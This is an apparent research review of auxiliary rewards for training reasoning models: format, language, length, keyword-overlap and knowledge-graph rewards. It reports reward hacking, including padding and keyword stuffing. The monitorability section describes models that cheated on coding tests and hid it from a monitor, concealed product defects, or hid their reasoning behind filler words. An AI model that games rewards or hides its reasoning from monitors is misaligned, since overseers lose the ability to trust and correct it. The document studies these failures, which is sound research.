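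When a model does not yet follow the format reliably, a format reward can make more answers usable without making many more correct. In one run of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, adding a format reward raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact matches with the reference answer rose by only 0.9 percentage points. The version with the format reward did better on two of three random seeds and worse on the third.

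Learning one template doesn't make a model good at following formats in general. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for using its tags throughout training, but it scored only 46.6% on IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions about their output. The score was 71.7% after DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the base model on readable examples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, notes that some teams rewarded only accuracy, and warns that format rewards may encourage reward hacking.

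### Rewarding format alone

A small open experiment tested what happens when only format earns a reward. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 100 grade-school maths problems. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution with the final answer inside answer tags. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded only correct answers, and a third weighted correctness at 0.7 and the tags at 0.3.

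| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct answers only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When the model was rewarded only for using the tags, 97% of its outputs followed the format by step 20. Accuracy had already fallen to 6% by then, so most of the drop happened while the model was still learning the tags. It may have learned to produce them without working through the problem. Once nearly every rollout passed the format check, the reward gave almost no signal, and nothing in the training could restore the lost accuracy.

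Format rewards saturate quickly because producing a few tags is much easier to learn than arithmetic. They are also easy to compute, since a program can check for the tags without a reference solution or a second model to read the text.

The conflict mostly disappeared in the combined run, which is closer to how developers use format rewards. Accuracy rose almost as much as when only correct answers were rewarded, and most outputs gained the tags. Each result comes from a single run on a tiny model, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to larger models.

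Results from Qwen models also need careful interpretation. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites findings that random and even incorrect rewards can work in place of correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. So if a Qwen model gets better at maths after a developer adds a format reward, the format may not be the cause.

### Finding the answer

Even a reward for correct answers depends partly on format, because a program has to find the answer before it can check it. The same experiment compared three ways of finding the answer in 500 outputs. A strict extractor read only the number inside the answer tags. A lenient one accepted the right number anywhere in the output, including the working. A third took the last number. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, identified the answer each output actually gave. Its judgments had matched the experimenter's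 on 48 of 50 test cases.

Taking the last number was the most accurate method. Its F1 score, which combines false matches and missed answers, was 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the lenient extractor and 0.47 for the strict one. The strict extractor rarely gave a false match but missed more than two-thirds of the answers it should have accepted, mostly because the model had left out the tags.

The experimenter then trained a model with each extractor as the reward and tested each model on 50 problems. The model trained with the most accurate extractor performed worst.

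| Extractor used for the reward | Accuracy, most likely token | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Strict | 48% | 28.2% |
| Lenient | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |

In the first test, the model always wrote its most likely next token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the answers. The second set of scores comes from checks during training, when the model sampled its tokens with some randomness and the last number counted as the answer. The last-number reward came second there. Its poor result in the first test amounts to seven problems out of 50 in a single run, which could plausibly be chance. An extractor that measures answers well is not necessarily the best one to train on, but these results are too weak to show that accurate extractors make bad rewards.

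The strict extractor also made the run's progress in maths look larger than it was, because most of the measured gain came from the model using the required tags more often. Measured accuracy rose from 10% to 27% during training, while the share of outputs with the tags rose from 41.7% to 89%. Accuracy among tagged outputs therefore rose only from about 24% (0.100 / 0.417) to about 30% (0.270 / 0.890).

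### Keeping the trace in one language

DeepSeek introduced its language-consistency reward because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its traces. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as

*R*_language = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If the target language is English, a trace with 180 English words and 20 Chinese ones scores 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, on both reasoning problems and general requests.

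DeepSeek tested whether the language-consistency reward hurt performance, using the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, whose language consistency had declined without it. With the reward, the model did about as well in maths but slightly worse in coding. Mixing languages may have helped the model with code, or the extra reward may have competed with the reward for correctness. DeepSeek kept the language-consistency reward anyway because people prefer traces they can read.

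Even so, R1 may reason and respond in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*.

Mistral wanted its models to reason in the user's language, so it translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. A small classifier identified the language of the problem, the trace and the answer, ignoring formulas and code. If all three matched, the response earned an extra reward of 0.1. Mistral reports that the model then followed the user's language with little mixing, even in languages outside the translated set, and maintained its reasoning performance. Neither company quantifies the loss in performance, but it seems to be small.

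Other recipes set different conditions. In *R3S* (2026), a method for multilingual reasoning, a correct answer earns the full reward only if the trace and the answer are both in the target language, the format is right and the text doesn't repeat itself. *FEVO* subtracts 0.5 only if neither Chinese nor English reaches a minimum share. On instruction-following tasks, the Jais 3 developers penalize letters from the wrong script, but only in the answer.

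The scoring method also matters. DeepSeek's word count penalizes every foreign word, even those the model needs to quote in a translation task. A classifier that picks one language for the whole trace can overlook a few stray words, though these may keep a reader from following it.

### What a format check leaves open

Some rewards also score surface features of the prose. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives up to 1 point for reaching 50 words and up to 1 for not repeating words. It adds 0.3 for punctuation and subtracts 0.3 if the text has fewer than five words. Fifty different random words followed by a full stop would therefore score the maximum of 2.3, and a fluent explanation that recommends the wrong drug would lose no points for the error.

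Checks on tags and language constrain where the reasoning goes and which language it is in, but they don't ensure that its steps make sense to a reader or reflect how the model reached its answer.

Format rewards are most useful for making the text easier to use for other purposes. A stable boundary between trace and answer lets a developer send the trace to a monitor and show the user only the answer, or score one without the other. If the text stays in one language, a person who reads that language or a monitor that can process it can follow the whole text. A tag check also puts little lasting pressure on the trace, since it stops affecting training once every rollout passes.

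## Do shorter or longer reasoning traces become easier to read?

A reward based on length is as easy to compute as one based on tags, since a program only has to count tokens. But rewarding shorter or longer traces doesn't reliably make them easier to read. A model trained to write less saves the reader time but tends to skip steps the reader needs. Rewarding longer traces may restore some of those steps, or it may just lead the model to repeat itself.

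Developers reward short traces mostly to save money, and any gain in readability is a side effect. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on problems that need far fewer.

### Four kinds of length reward

In the formulas below, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *L* is the length in tokens. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize length only when the answer is correct:

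*R* = *c* × (1 − *α* × *σ*(*z*)), where *z* = (*L* − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for the same question, so the penalty isn't larger for hard questions that need long traces. The sigmoid function *σ* turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Because *α* is less than 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

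Suppose a model produces two correct rollouts, of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and one wrong one. The correct rollouts have a mean length of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. With *α* = 0.4, the rewards are:

| Rollout | *z* | *σ*(*z*) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | +1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | not used | not used | 0 |

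Arora and Zanette compute a rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts from its own reward. The short correct trace gets +0.54, the long one +0.26 and the wrong one −0.80. Without the wrong rollout, the two correct ones would get +0.18 and −0.18, so training would make the longer one less likely, even if only that one spelled out its steps. With two correct rollouts, the rewards don't depend on how much longer one is than the other, so lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens give the same rewards as 1,000 and 3,000.

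With this penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, and 16% fewer on the AIME with slightly higher accuracy. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar penalty but makes it stronger when more rollouts in the group are correct, so it is strongest on easy questions. DRPO, a method described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), also favors shorter correct answers but keeps the training signal positive for long correct ones.

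A second kind of reward sets a target length:

*R* = *c* − *α* × |*L* − *L*_target|

*ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that use length targets. L1 tells the model in the prompt how many tokens to think for, and O1-Pruner sets a target relative to a reference model. The paper argues that a fixed budget is impractical when a problem's difficulty isn't known in advance. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) sets only an upper limit. It penalizes correct answers that exceed half the maximum length when the prompt asks for a moderate response, or a quarter when it asks for a short one.

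A third kind applies only near the token limit. *Towards Flash Thinking* gives −1 to a response that runs over, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. A gentler version increases the penalty gradually over the last *B* tokens before the limit:

penalty = (*L* − (*L*_max − *B*)) / *B*, kept between 0 and 1

With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, the length penalty is zero for a trace of 12,000 tokens and 0.5 for one of 14,000. Most traces never reach the buffer, so the penalty has little effect on how the model writes.

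The fourth kind is a bonus for length:

*R* = *c* + *b* × *L*

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used a bonus of 0.01 per token as an experimental control, so 100 extra tokens added as much reward as a correct answer.

### When a penalty goes too far

A length penalty can make a model stop reasoning almost entirely. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with a bonus for short correct answers. In some runs they also added a length term for wrong answers. After 1,200 steps, the results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were:

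| Weight of the length term on wrong answers | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to applying the length penalty to wrong answers. When every rollout in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so if the penalty favors short text, the model learns to produce short wrong answers. In such groups, GRPO's normalization cancels the penalty's weight, as it does for other auxiliary rewards, which would explain why a weight of 0.01 did as much damage as 0.10.

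The explanation is plausible, but these runs are weak evidence for it. One of the two runs without the term also collapsed. And the formula printed for the other runs subtracts *β*(1 − *L*/*L*_max) from a wrong answer's reward, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. Either the formula has a sign error or something else caused the collapse. The paper's wider comparison of 11 rewards does support the explanation, since the rewards that steadily penalized the length of wrong answers all collapsed.

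One method rewards brevity only in correct answers. It measures brevity against a budget based on the length of the model's recent correct answers, and reduces the pressure to be brief when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with about the same accuracy.

### What compression leaves out

Anwar and colleagues tested what a milder penalty does to the text. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science questions from a set called GPQA. The penalty applied only when all eight rollouts for a question were correct:

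*R* = *c* − (*L* − median) / (longest − median)

Rollouts at or below the median length lost nothing, and the longest lost its whole reward.

A language model then scored the traces on the 0-to-4 scales that Emmons and colleagues designed for legibility and coverage. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two scores, so a fully legible trace (4) with half the needed reasoning (2) would get √8, or about 2.8. The table shows results before training, after 100 steps and after 200. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

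| Test | Median tokens | Combined score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 881 → 367 → 261 | 3.794 → 3.617 → 3.480 | 50.4% → 46.5% → 44.3% |
| AIME | 2,646 → 1,583 → 1,255 | 3.869 → 3.734 → 3.628 | 77.9% → 60.8% → 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 258 → 115 → 89 | 3.958 → 3.910 → 3.872 | 78.6% → 76.7% → 75.5% |

After 200 steps, the combined score had dropped by 0.31 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.24 on the AIME and 0.09 on MMLU-Pro. These drops are about 8%, 6% and 2% of the scale, which is small for traces that had lost 50% to 70% of their tokens. The drop was larger for the weakest traces, with the average falling by 0.50 when Anwar and colleagues kept only the lowest-scoring of four traces for each GPQA-Diamond question.

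Coverage on GPQA-Diamond fell by 0.44, more than the combined score did, so legibility must have fallen less. The compressed traces were still mostly readable but left things out. For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks which of ten statements about neural networks is true. In the compressed trace, the model notes that many are false and picks the right one. A reader can follow that easily but can't see why the model rejected the other nine.

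The legibility scale also doesn't measure how long a trace takes to read. A reader who only wants the gist may well find a 261-token trace easier than an 881-token one, though someone checking the answer would probably prefer the longer trace.

The paper calls the effect on accuracy slight. That is fair for two of the tests, but accuracy on the AIME fell by 19 percentage points, even though the penalty did not apply to wrong answers. The training questions were all science, so the model may have learned to keep its reasoning short on those and then done the same on maths problems that needed more work.

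More worryingly, a model under pressure to be brief might invent its own shorthand. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary language could be compressed much further, so training could push a trace toward a more efficient language that people can't read. They also expect length penalties to remove any information that the model doesn't need to reach its answer. The GPT-OSS results fit the second prediction better, though 200 steps is a short run.

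Compression also made the model somewhat better at controlling what it wrote in its trace. When told to follow rules about its reasoning text, the original model complied 3.2% of the time and the compressed one 9.1%. A model has fewer chances to break a rule in a short trace, and adjusting for this lowers the compressed model's rate to 6.1%. More control can be a drawback, because a model could use it to keep something out of its trace. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI study, treats it as a warning sign.

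### What a length bonus adds

If compression removes useful steps, rewarding longer traces might restore them. Anwar and colleagues tried this as a control for their main method, which rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. They applied the length bonus to the compressed GPT-OSS model and to several other models whose behaviour a monitor had to detect or predict.

| Test | Typical tokens | Measure | Before → after length bonus |
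|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 331 → 754 | Combined score | 3.480 → 3.702 |
| AIME | 1,255 → 2,037 | Combined score | 3.628 → 3.797 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89 → 180 | Combined score | 3.872 → 3.934 |
| Coding | 53 → 233 | Cheating caught | 1.4% → 3.9% |
| Customer support | 108 → 370 | Deception caught | 32% → 38% |
| HarmBench | 482 → 499 | Balanced accuracy | 63.3% → 58.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 487 → 500 | Balanced accuracy | 67.0% → 64.7% |
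| SORRY-Bench | 484 → 500 | Balanced accuracy | 66.8% → 61.4% |

After compression, the bonus recovered about 70% of the lost score on each of the first three tests and did slightly better than the paper's main method, though with longer traces. On AIME and MMLU-Pro, the traces were still shorter than before compression.

The coding model had learned to cheat on tests and hide this from a monitor. The length reward made its traces more than four times as long, but the monitor still caught only 4% of the cheating. The main method produced traces of about the same length, and the monitor caught 37%. In customer support, where the model had learned to conceal product defects, the length reward led to a small gain that was within the margin of error.

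In the last three tests, a monitor predicted from part of a trace whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy averages the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing gives 50%. The length bonus made these predictions worse. But the traces were already close to their 500-token cap, so these tests show little about the effect of longer traces.

The reward also differed between tests. After compression, the model received the length bonus on top of a reward for correct answers, while the other tests rewarded only length. The results after compression may be better partly because training still rewarded the model for solving the problem.

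When length was the only reward, the models padded their reasoning traces. The customer-support model wrote long, repetitive lists of procedures. After 50 training steps, 179 of its 800 rollouts never finished, and another 37 ran past 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The coding model copied its finished program into its trace. In a longer run, this copying accounted for nearly all the cheating that the monitor caught, because the monitor could now read the code itself. The amount of cheating caught therefore makes the reasoning look more readable than it was, since the model had explained nothing.

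Padding also appeared when the bonus was less direct. Dumitru and colleagues tested an existing "cosine" reward, meant to shorten correct answers and encourage the model to keep working when it is wrong. A correct answer earns 2 at zero length, falling to 1 at the limit of 14,336 tokens. A wrong answer earns −10 at zero length, rising to 0 at the limit. Near the limit, a wrong answer earns only one point less than a correct one, and a model that often fails gains most by writing more.

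One of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models tested wrote about a third more tokens on average and became slightly more accurate. The other wrote nearly three times as much, and its average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 29.6%. Its traces became six times as long on grade-school maths, which needs the least reasoning.

A developer can reward length by accident. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes a company that trained its model's traces against a reward model biased toward long reasoning. The company repeatedly caught the model exploiting this bias and found the problem difficult to fix.

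### Longer traces and monitors

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. When they ran OpenAI models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before answering, monitorability tended to rise with trace length. Monitorability also roughly followed length during the reinforcement learning of two large OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

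This correlation doesn't show that rewarding length would have the same effect. A model set to think harder writes more because it does more of its reasoning in the trace, but a model rewarded for each token can write more without reasoning more, as the coding model did. Length also doesn't fully explain how much cheating the monitor catches. Among coding traces of 61 to 150 tokens, the monitor caught 2% of the cheating before training with Anwar and colleagues' main method and 32% after it.

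Guan and colleagues saw something similar when they deliberately rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. At first the model hid it mainly by writing much less. Then the length levelled off, but monitorability kept falling. Some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

Their results also suggest a way to get longer, more informative traces without rewarding length. A developer can often replace a model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at high effort. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

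### Asking for conciseness instead of counting tokens

A token count can't tell a missing step from a missing digression. Dumitru and colleagues therefore asked a language model to judge how concise each trace was, on a scale from 1 to 10, while ignoring whether the answer was right. The reward for a score *s* is

*R* = *c* × *s* / 10

One example compares three traces answering a question about feeding ducks on a frozen pond. Two are 24 tokens long, but one gives its reasons directly and scores 8, while the other hedges vaguely and scores 5. The third spends 71 tokens on barometric readings and quacking frequency before recommending the same food, cracked corn, and scores 2. A length penalty would treat the first two alike.

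The judge scores only traces with correct answers, which kept the cost below $9 per training run for a small model. A second version also rewards conciseness when the answer is wrong, and rewards accuracy separately.

The table compares the method with Arora and Zanette's length penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It averages results over five tests of maths, science and general knowledge, and gives length as a percentage of the original model's.

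| Training | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 45.3% |
| Conciseness, judged by GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 49.3% |
| Length penalty, *α* = 0.2 | 43.7% | 49.3% |
| Length penalty, *α* = 0.6 | 34.6% | 43.5% |
| Conciseness, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.4% | 46.7% |
| Length penalty, *α* = 0.9 | 13.9% | 23.2% |

Conciseness training has a modest advantage over the length penalty when both shorten traces moderately, and a large one when they shorten them a lot. At around an eighth of the original length, the model trained for conciseness was slightly more accurate than before, while the one trained with the length penalty had lost about half its accuracy. The benefit was less clear on the second model, where conciseness training cut traces to 26% of their original length but reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 46.7%.

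How much the traces shortened depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4.1 nano, a weaker judge, the traces stayed at 95% of their original length, probably because its scores were too noisy to learn from. The method has no penalty weight to tune, but choosing a judge has much the same effect as tuning one.

The model trained with this reward also adjusted the length of its reasoning to the problem. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the second version used 118 tokens instead of 3,686 and was more accurate. On the hardest problems, the first version gained 7.5 points of accuracy but only halved the length. The second used up to 3.6 times fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 50.0% to 47.8%. The paper's summary of the hardest problems combines the first version's accuracy gain with the second version's token reduction.

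The evidence that these traces are easier to read is weaker. During training, the judge's average score for the second version rose from 4.5 to 7.1 out of 10. With a mild length penalty, it rose only from 4.75 to 5.5, although the traces became much shorter. This supports the idea that short and concise are different. But the same judge supplied the reward, so a higher score partly shows that the model learned to write what this judge scores highly. Dumitru and colleagues warn that rewarding conciseness could suppress relevant steps, and a judge that checks only for redundancy has no basis for penalizing a missing step.

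## How do keyword rewards work, and how can they be gamed?

A missing step is easier to catch if the developer has a good solution to compare against. A keyword reward compares the two by counting the words that the model's text shares with a reference, such as a tutor's explanation or a stronger model's answer. It takes little compute and can work well when the developer chooses the words carefully and also rewards correct answers. But a text can contain all the right words and still make the wrong claim. Models have also learned during training to include the expected words without improving what they write.

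### Three ways to count words

The simplest keyword reward is keyword recall, the share of expected words that appear anywhere in the text. Suppose the reference is "the enzyme lowers the activation energy" and the keywords are "enzyme", "lowers", "activation" and "energy". A text with three of them scores 0.75, whatever else it contains.

Ordered keyword matching also checks the order of the keywords. It finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, with other words allowed in between. The string "energy activation lowers enzyme" has a keyword recall of 1, but its keywords are in reverse order, so the longest match is one keyword and the score is 1/4.

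ROUGE-L applies the same idea to every word. It comes from *ROUGE* (2004), a package of measures for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. If *LCS* is the length of the longest word sequence that the two texts share in order, then

precision = *LCS* / words in the generated text

recall = *LCS* / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the text adds words that don't match, recall falls when it leaves out words from the reference, and F1 is high only if both are high. The table shows the scores of five texts against the six-word reference about the enzyme.

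| Generated text | *LCS* | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the enzyme raises the activation energy | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| this catalyst reduces the barrier to reaction | 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| the enzyme never lowers the activation energy | 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| how does the enzyme change the activation energy | 5 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| enzyme lowers activation energy | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

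Replacing "lowers" with "raises" reverses the claim but leaves five of the six words in place. The second text is an accurate paraphrase, since an enzyme is a catalyst and activation energy is a barrier to reaction, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference. If a model produced these two texts for the same question, this reward would train it toward the false one.

Adding "never" lowers the score even less than swapping the verb does. Restating the question without answering it scores 0.71, and a bare list of keywords scores much higher than the readable paraphrase. The longer the text, the less a negation lowers the score. A copy of a 200-word reference with one added "not" has an F1 of 0.998.

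### What models have done in training

Researchers found that rewarding word overlap can make text less readable before reasoning models existed. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used reinforcement learning to raise a summarizer's ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap, on news articles. An evaluator rated summaries of 100 articles for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had written them. The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-L score but the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, cut-off sentences.

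Combining the ROUGE reward with the ordinary training objective solved the problem. Of the models the researchers trained, the combined model wrote the most readable and relevant summaries, and its ROUGE scores were still higher than those from ordinary training alone. The ordinary objective teaches a model to predict human-written text, which probably kept its sentences natural while the reward encouraged it to use words from the reference summaries.

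Keyword stuffing has also appeared in training. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the percentage of reference keywords in its response. The model wrote excessively long responses to fit in more keywords, and it performed far worse than a model trained with ordered matching.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure involving whole points rather than words. The researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human-written ones. When the reward measured recall, the model produced far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. Switching to F1 should discourage this, because every critique that matches nothing lowers precision. But after longer training, the model began repeating the same critique, and the similarity reward rose while the outcome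 reward fell.

A model can game F1 by repeating a matching critique if each copy counts as a match. With one matching critique and one irrelevant one, precision is 0.5, and eight more copies of the matching critique would raise it to 0.9. In this case a language model did the matching, so the researchers told it to check for repeated arguments first.

The evidence on copying is weaker. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) rewarded a medical model partly for how many words its output shared with a reasoning trace from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This reward did worse than one based on medical facts. They suspect that the model learned to imitate the look of expert reasoning instead of its logic, but they did not test this directly.

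| Exploit | Why the score rises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stuffing in expected words or points | Recall ignores everything else in the text | Observed |
| Repeating a matching point | Each copy may count as another match | Observed |
| Writing broken sentences | Word overlap does not measure grammar | Observed |
| Imitating an expert's wording | Similar phrasing scores well whatever the logic | Suspected |
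| Copying the question | The question and reference share words | Possible |
| Negating or reversing a claim | Only one or two words change | Possible |

None of these papers reports a model that learned to negate claims or restate questions for reward. This may rarely happen, since false claims tend to go with wrong answers, which most training setups penalize. It may also be that nobody looked, because a high score gives developers little reason to read the text.

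### The strongest case for keyword rewards

Word matching can be a good guide to quality. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short word sequences in a text also appear in a reference. On general instruction-following data, BLEU agreed with human preferences about as well as strong reward models did. The researchers then selected difficult instructions and used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. Across four benchmarks and three base models, the resulting models were competitive with ones trained with a reward model, and human evaluators rated the outputs of both about equally good.

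Good references probably explain much of this. Text that resembles an excellent reference is likely to be good too, as long as the model hasn't begun to exploit the measure.

Jiang and colleagues get more from the reference by choosing which words to reward. Their method, RLVRR, starts with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, listing the key points that a response must cover. For each point, it extracts short keywords from the reference, which together make up about 15% of the text. The reward for one key point is

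score = longest ordered keyword match / the larger of the two keyword counts

and the content reward is the average over all key points. With several references, the method uses the best match for each point.

Suppose a key point has the keywords "enzyme", "activation energy" and "reaction rate", each appearing once in the reference. A response that uses each keyword once, in that order, scores 3/3. A response that goes through the list twice also has an ordered match of three, but it contains six keywords, so it scores 3/6. Plain recall would score both responses 3/3.

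RLVRR's content reward counts only keywords, so padding between them doesn't affect it. The style reward helps counter padding by checking the response for features of the reference's style, such as its length and use of headings or lists. GPT-4o-mini writes these checks as short Python programs and gives each one a weight. RLVRR then averages the content and style rewards.

The table shows average scores on five tests of open-ended instruction following. All methods used 10,000 training examples except where noted.

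| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR did slightly better than fine-tuning on ten times as much data. Preparing the keywords and checks cost about $21, and computing the reward added less than 1% to training time. BLEU did noticeably worse than the reward model here, unlike in *BLEUBERI*. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues sampled their training instructions at random instead of selecting hard ones.

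Further tests on the smaller model show which parts of the design mattered.

| Version of RLVRR | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1 |
| Without style checks | 28.3 |
| With randomly chosen keywords | 27.0 |
| Without the content reward | 18.1 |
| With plain keyword recall instead of ordered matching | 17.8 |

Rewarding plain keyword recall did no better than having no content reward. Randomly chosen keywords still worked fairly well when their order counted. So most of the benefit seems to come from a reward formula that is hard to satisfy by keyword stuffing, and a smaller part from choosing the best keywords.

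RLVRR scores responses to open-ended requests, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning traces. In one maths experiment, a model trained with RLVRR to match a reference did nearly as well as a model rewarded for correct answers, averaging 51.1% on six tests compared with 51.9%. The experiment did not measure whether the reasoning was easier to follow. Like ROUGE-L, ordered matching can miss negation. A response stating that an enzyme never lowers the activation energy can still contain every keyword in the right order.

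### Rewarding the facts along a path

A developer can get a more principled list of words from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as "substantia nigra produces dopamine" and "dopamine inhibits the striatum". Together, these two facts form a two-step path that a language model can turn into an exam question. The developer then knows which concepts a good reasoning trace should mention.

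Kansal and Jha introduced this reward for medicine. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, adapted it to a graph built from a single textbook. In the neuroscience version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer can also earn a path reward:

*R*_path = min((0.8 × coverage + 0.3 × *h*) × *ρ*, 0.8)

Coverage is the share of path concepts that the trace mentions. The term *h* is 1 if the trace mentions at least two path concepts and 0 otherwise, and *ρ* reduces the reward when the trace is repetitive. Very long outputs get a separate penalty, because a model could otherwise keep generating text until it happened to mention the right concepts.

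The path reward is gated, so a wrong answer never earns it. The original medical formula has no gate. It gives 0.1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and up to 1.5 for covering the path. Leaving out the repetition and length penalties, the two designs give these totals:

| Rollout | Medical, no gate | Neuroscience, gated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, mentions every concept | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Correct, mentions none | 0.1 | 1.0 |
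| Wrong, mentions every concept | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, mentions none | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Without the gate, a wrong answer that names all the concepts beats a correct answer that names none. The gate removes that incentive.

The medical model improved even without a gate. It answered 83.6% of test questions correctly after reinforcement learning, compared with 76.0% for a model that Kansal and Jha only fine-tuned. The gains were largest on questions needing four or five steps, although the training questions needed at most three. Responses that mentioned the right concepts were presumably correct often enough that the loophole didn't matter much.

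In neuroscience, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 78.1% to 87.3%, and reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised it to 89.5%. Stephen and Jha credit the path reward with the second gain, but they didn't train a comparison model with a reward for correct answers alone, so ordinary RLVR might have produced some or all of that gain.

Even with a gate, a correct answer can earn the full path reward without naming every concept on the path. If each concept counts once, a two-step path has three concepts, and mentioning any two gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 0.83, which is over the cap. The formula also ignores the relations between concepts, so a trace could state that dopamine excites the striatum and lose no reward. When Stephen and Jha read traces that led to wrong answers, they repeatedly found the right concepts joined by the wrong relation, such as a modulating effect described as inhibitory.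 Those traces earned no path reward, so the reward may not have caused the error, but it does nothing to correct the error when the answer is right.

The paper's showcase example raises doubts about how closely the traces follow the graph. The question describes mice with certain neurons silenced, and the graph path runs from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement. Stephen and Jha describe the trace as moving along this path step by step, but neither interneurons nor the cerebellum appear in the printed trace. The model instead notes which abilities the mice have kept and rules out three of the four options, which is clear and sensible reasoning but doesn't follow the path.

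### Rewarding the parts of an argument

A reward can score the role each sentence plays rather than the particular words it contains. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) builds such a reward from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, in which evidence supports a claim and a warrant explains why the evidence supports it. It adds two labels from psychology, for sentences in which the model checks its progress or evaluates its reasoning.

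A small classifier assigns up to eight labels to each sentence. Kim and Yang trained it on about 100,000 sentences labelled by larger language models. On 400 sentences labelled by people, its average F1 was 0.67. It was best at spotting qualifiers such as "probably" (0.82), which have obvious verbal cues, and worst at warrants (0.55), which are often implicit. People also found the task hard and agreed only moderately with one another.

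The reward then combines two scores:

TRACE = 0.7 × validity + 0.3 × coherence

Validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over the trace. Coherence compares the number of good transitions, such as a warrant followed by a claim, with the number of bad ones, such as one expression of doubt followed by another:

coherence = ½ × ((good − bad) / all transitions + 1)

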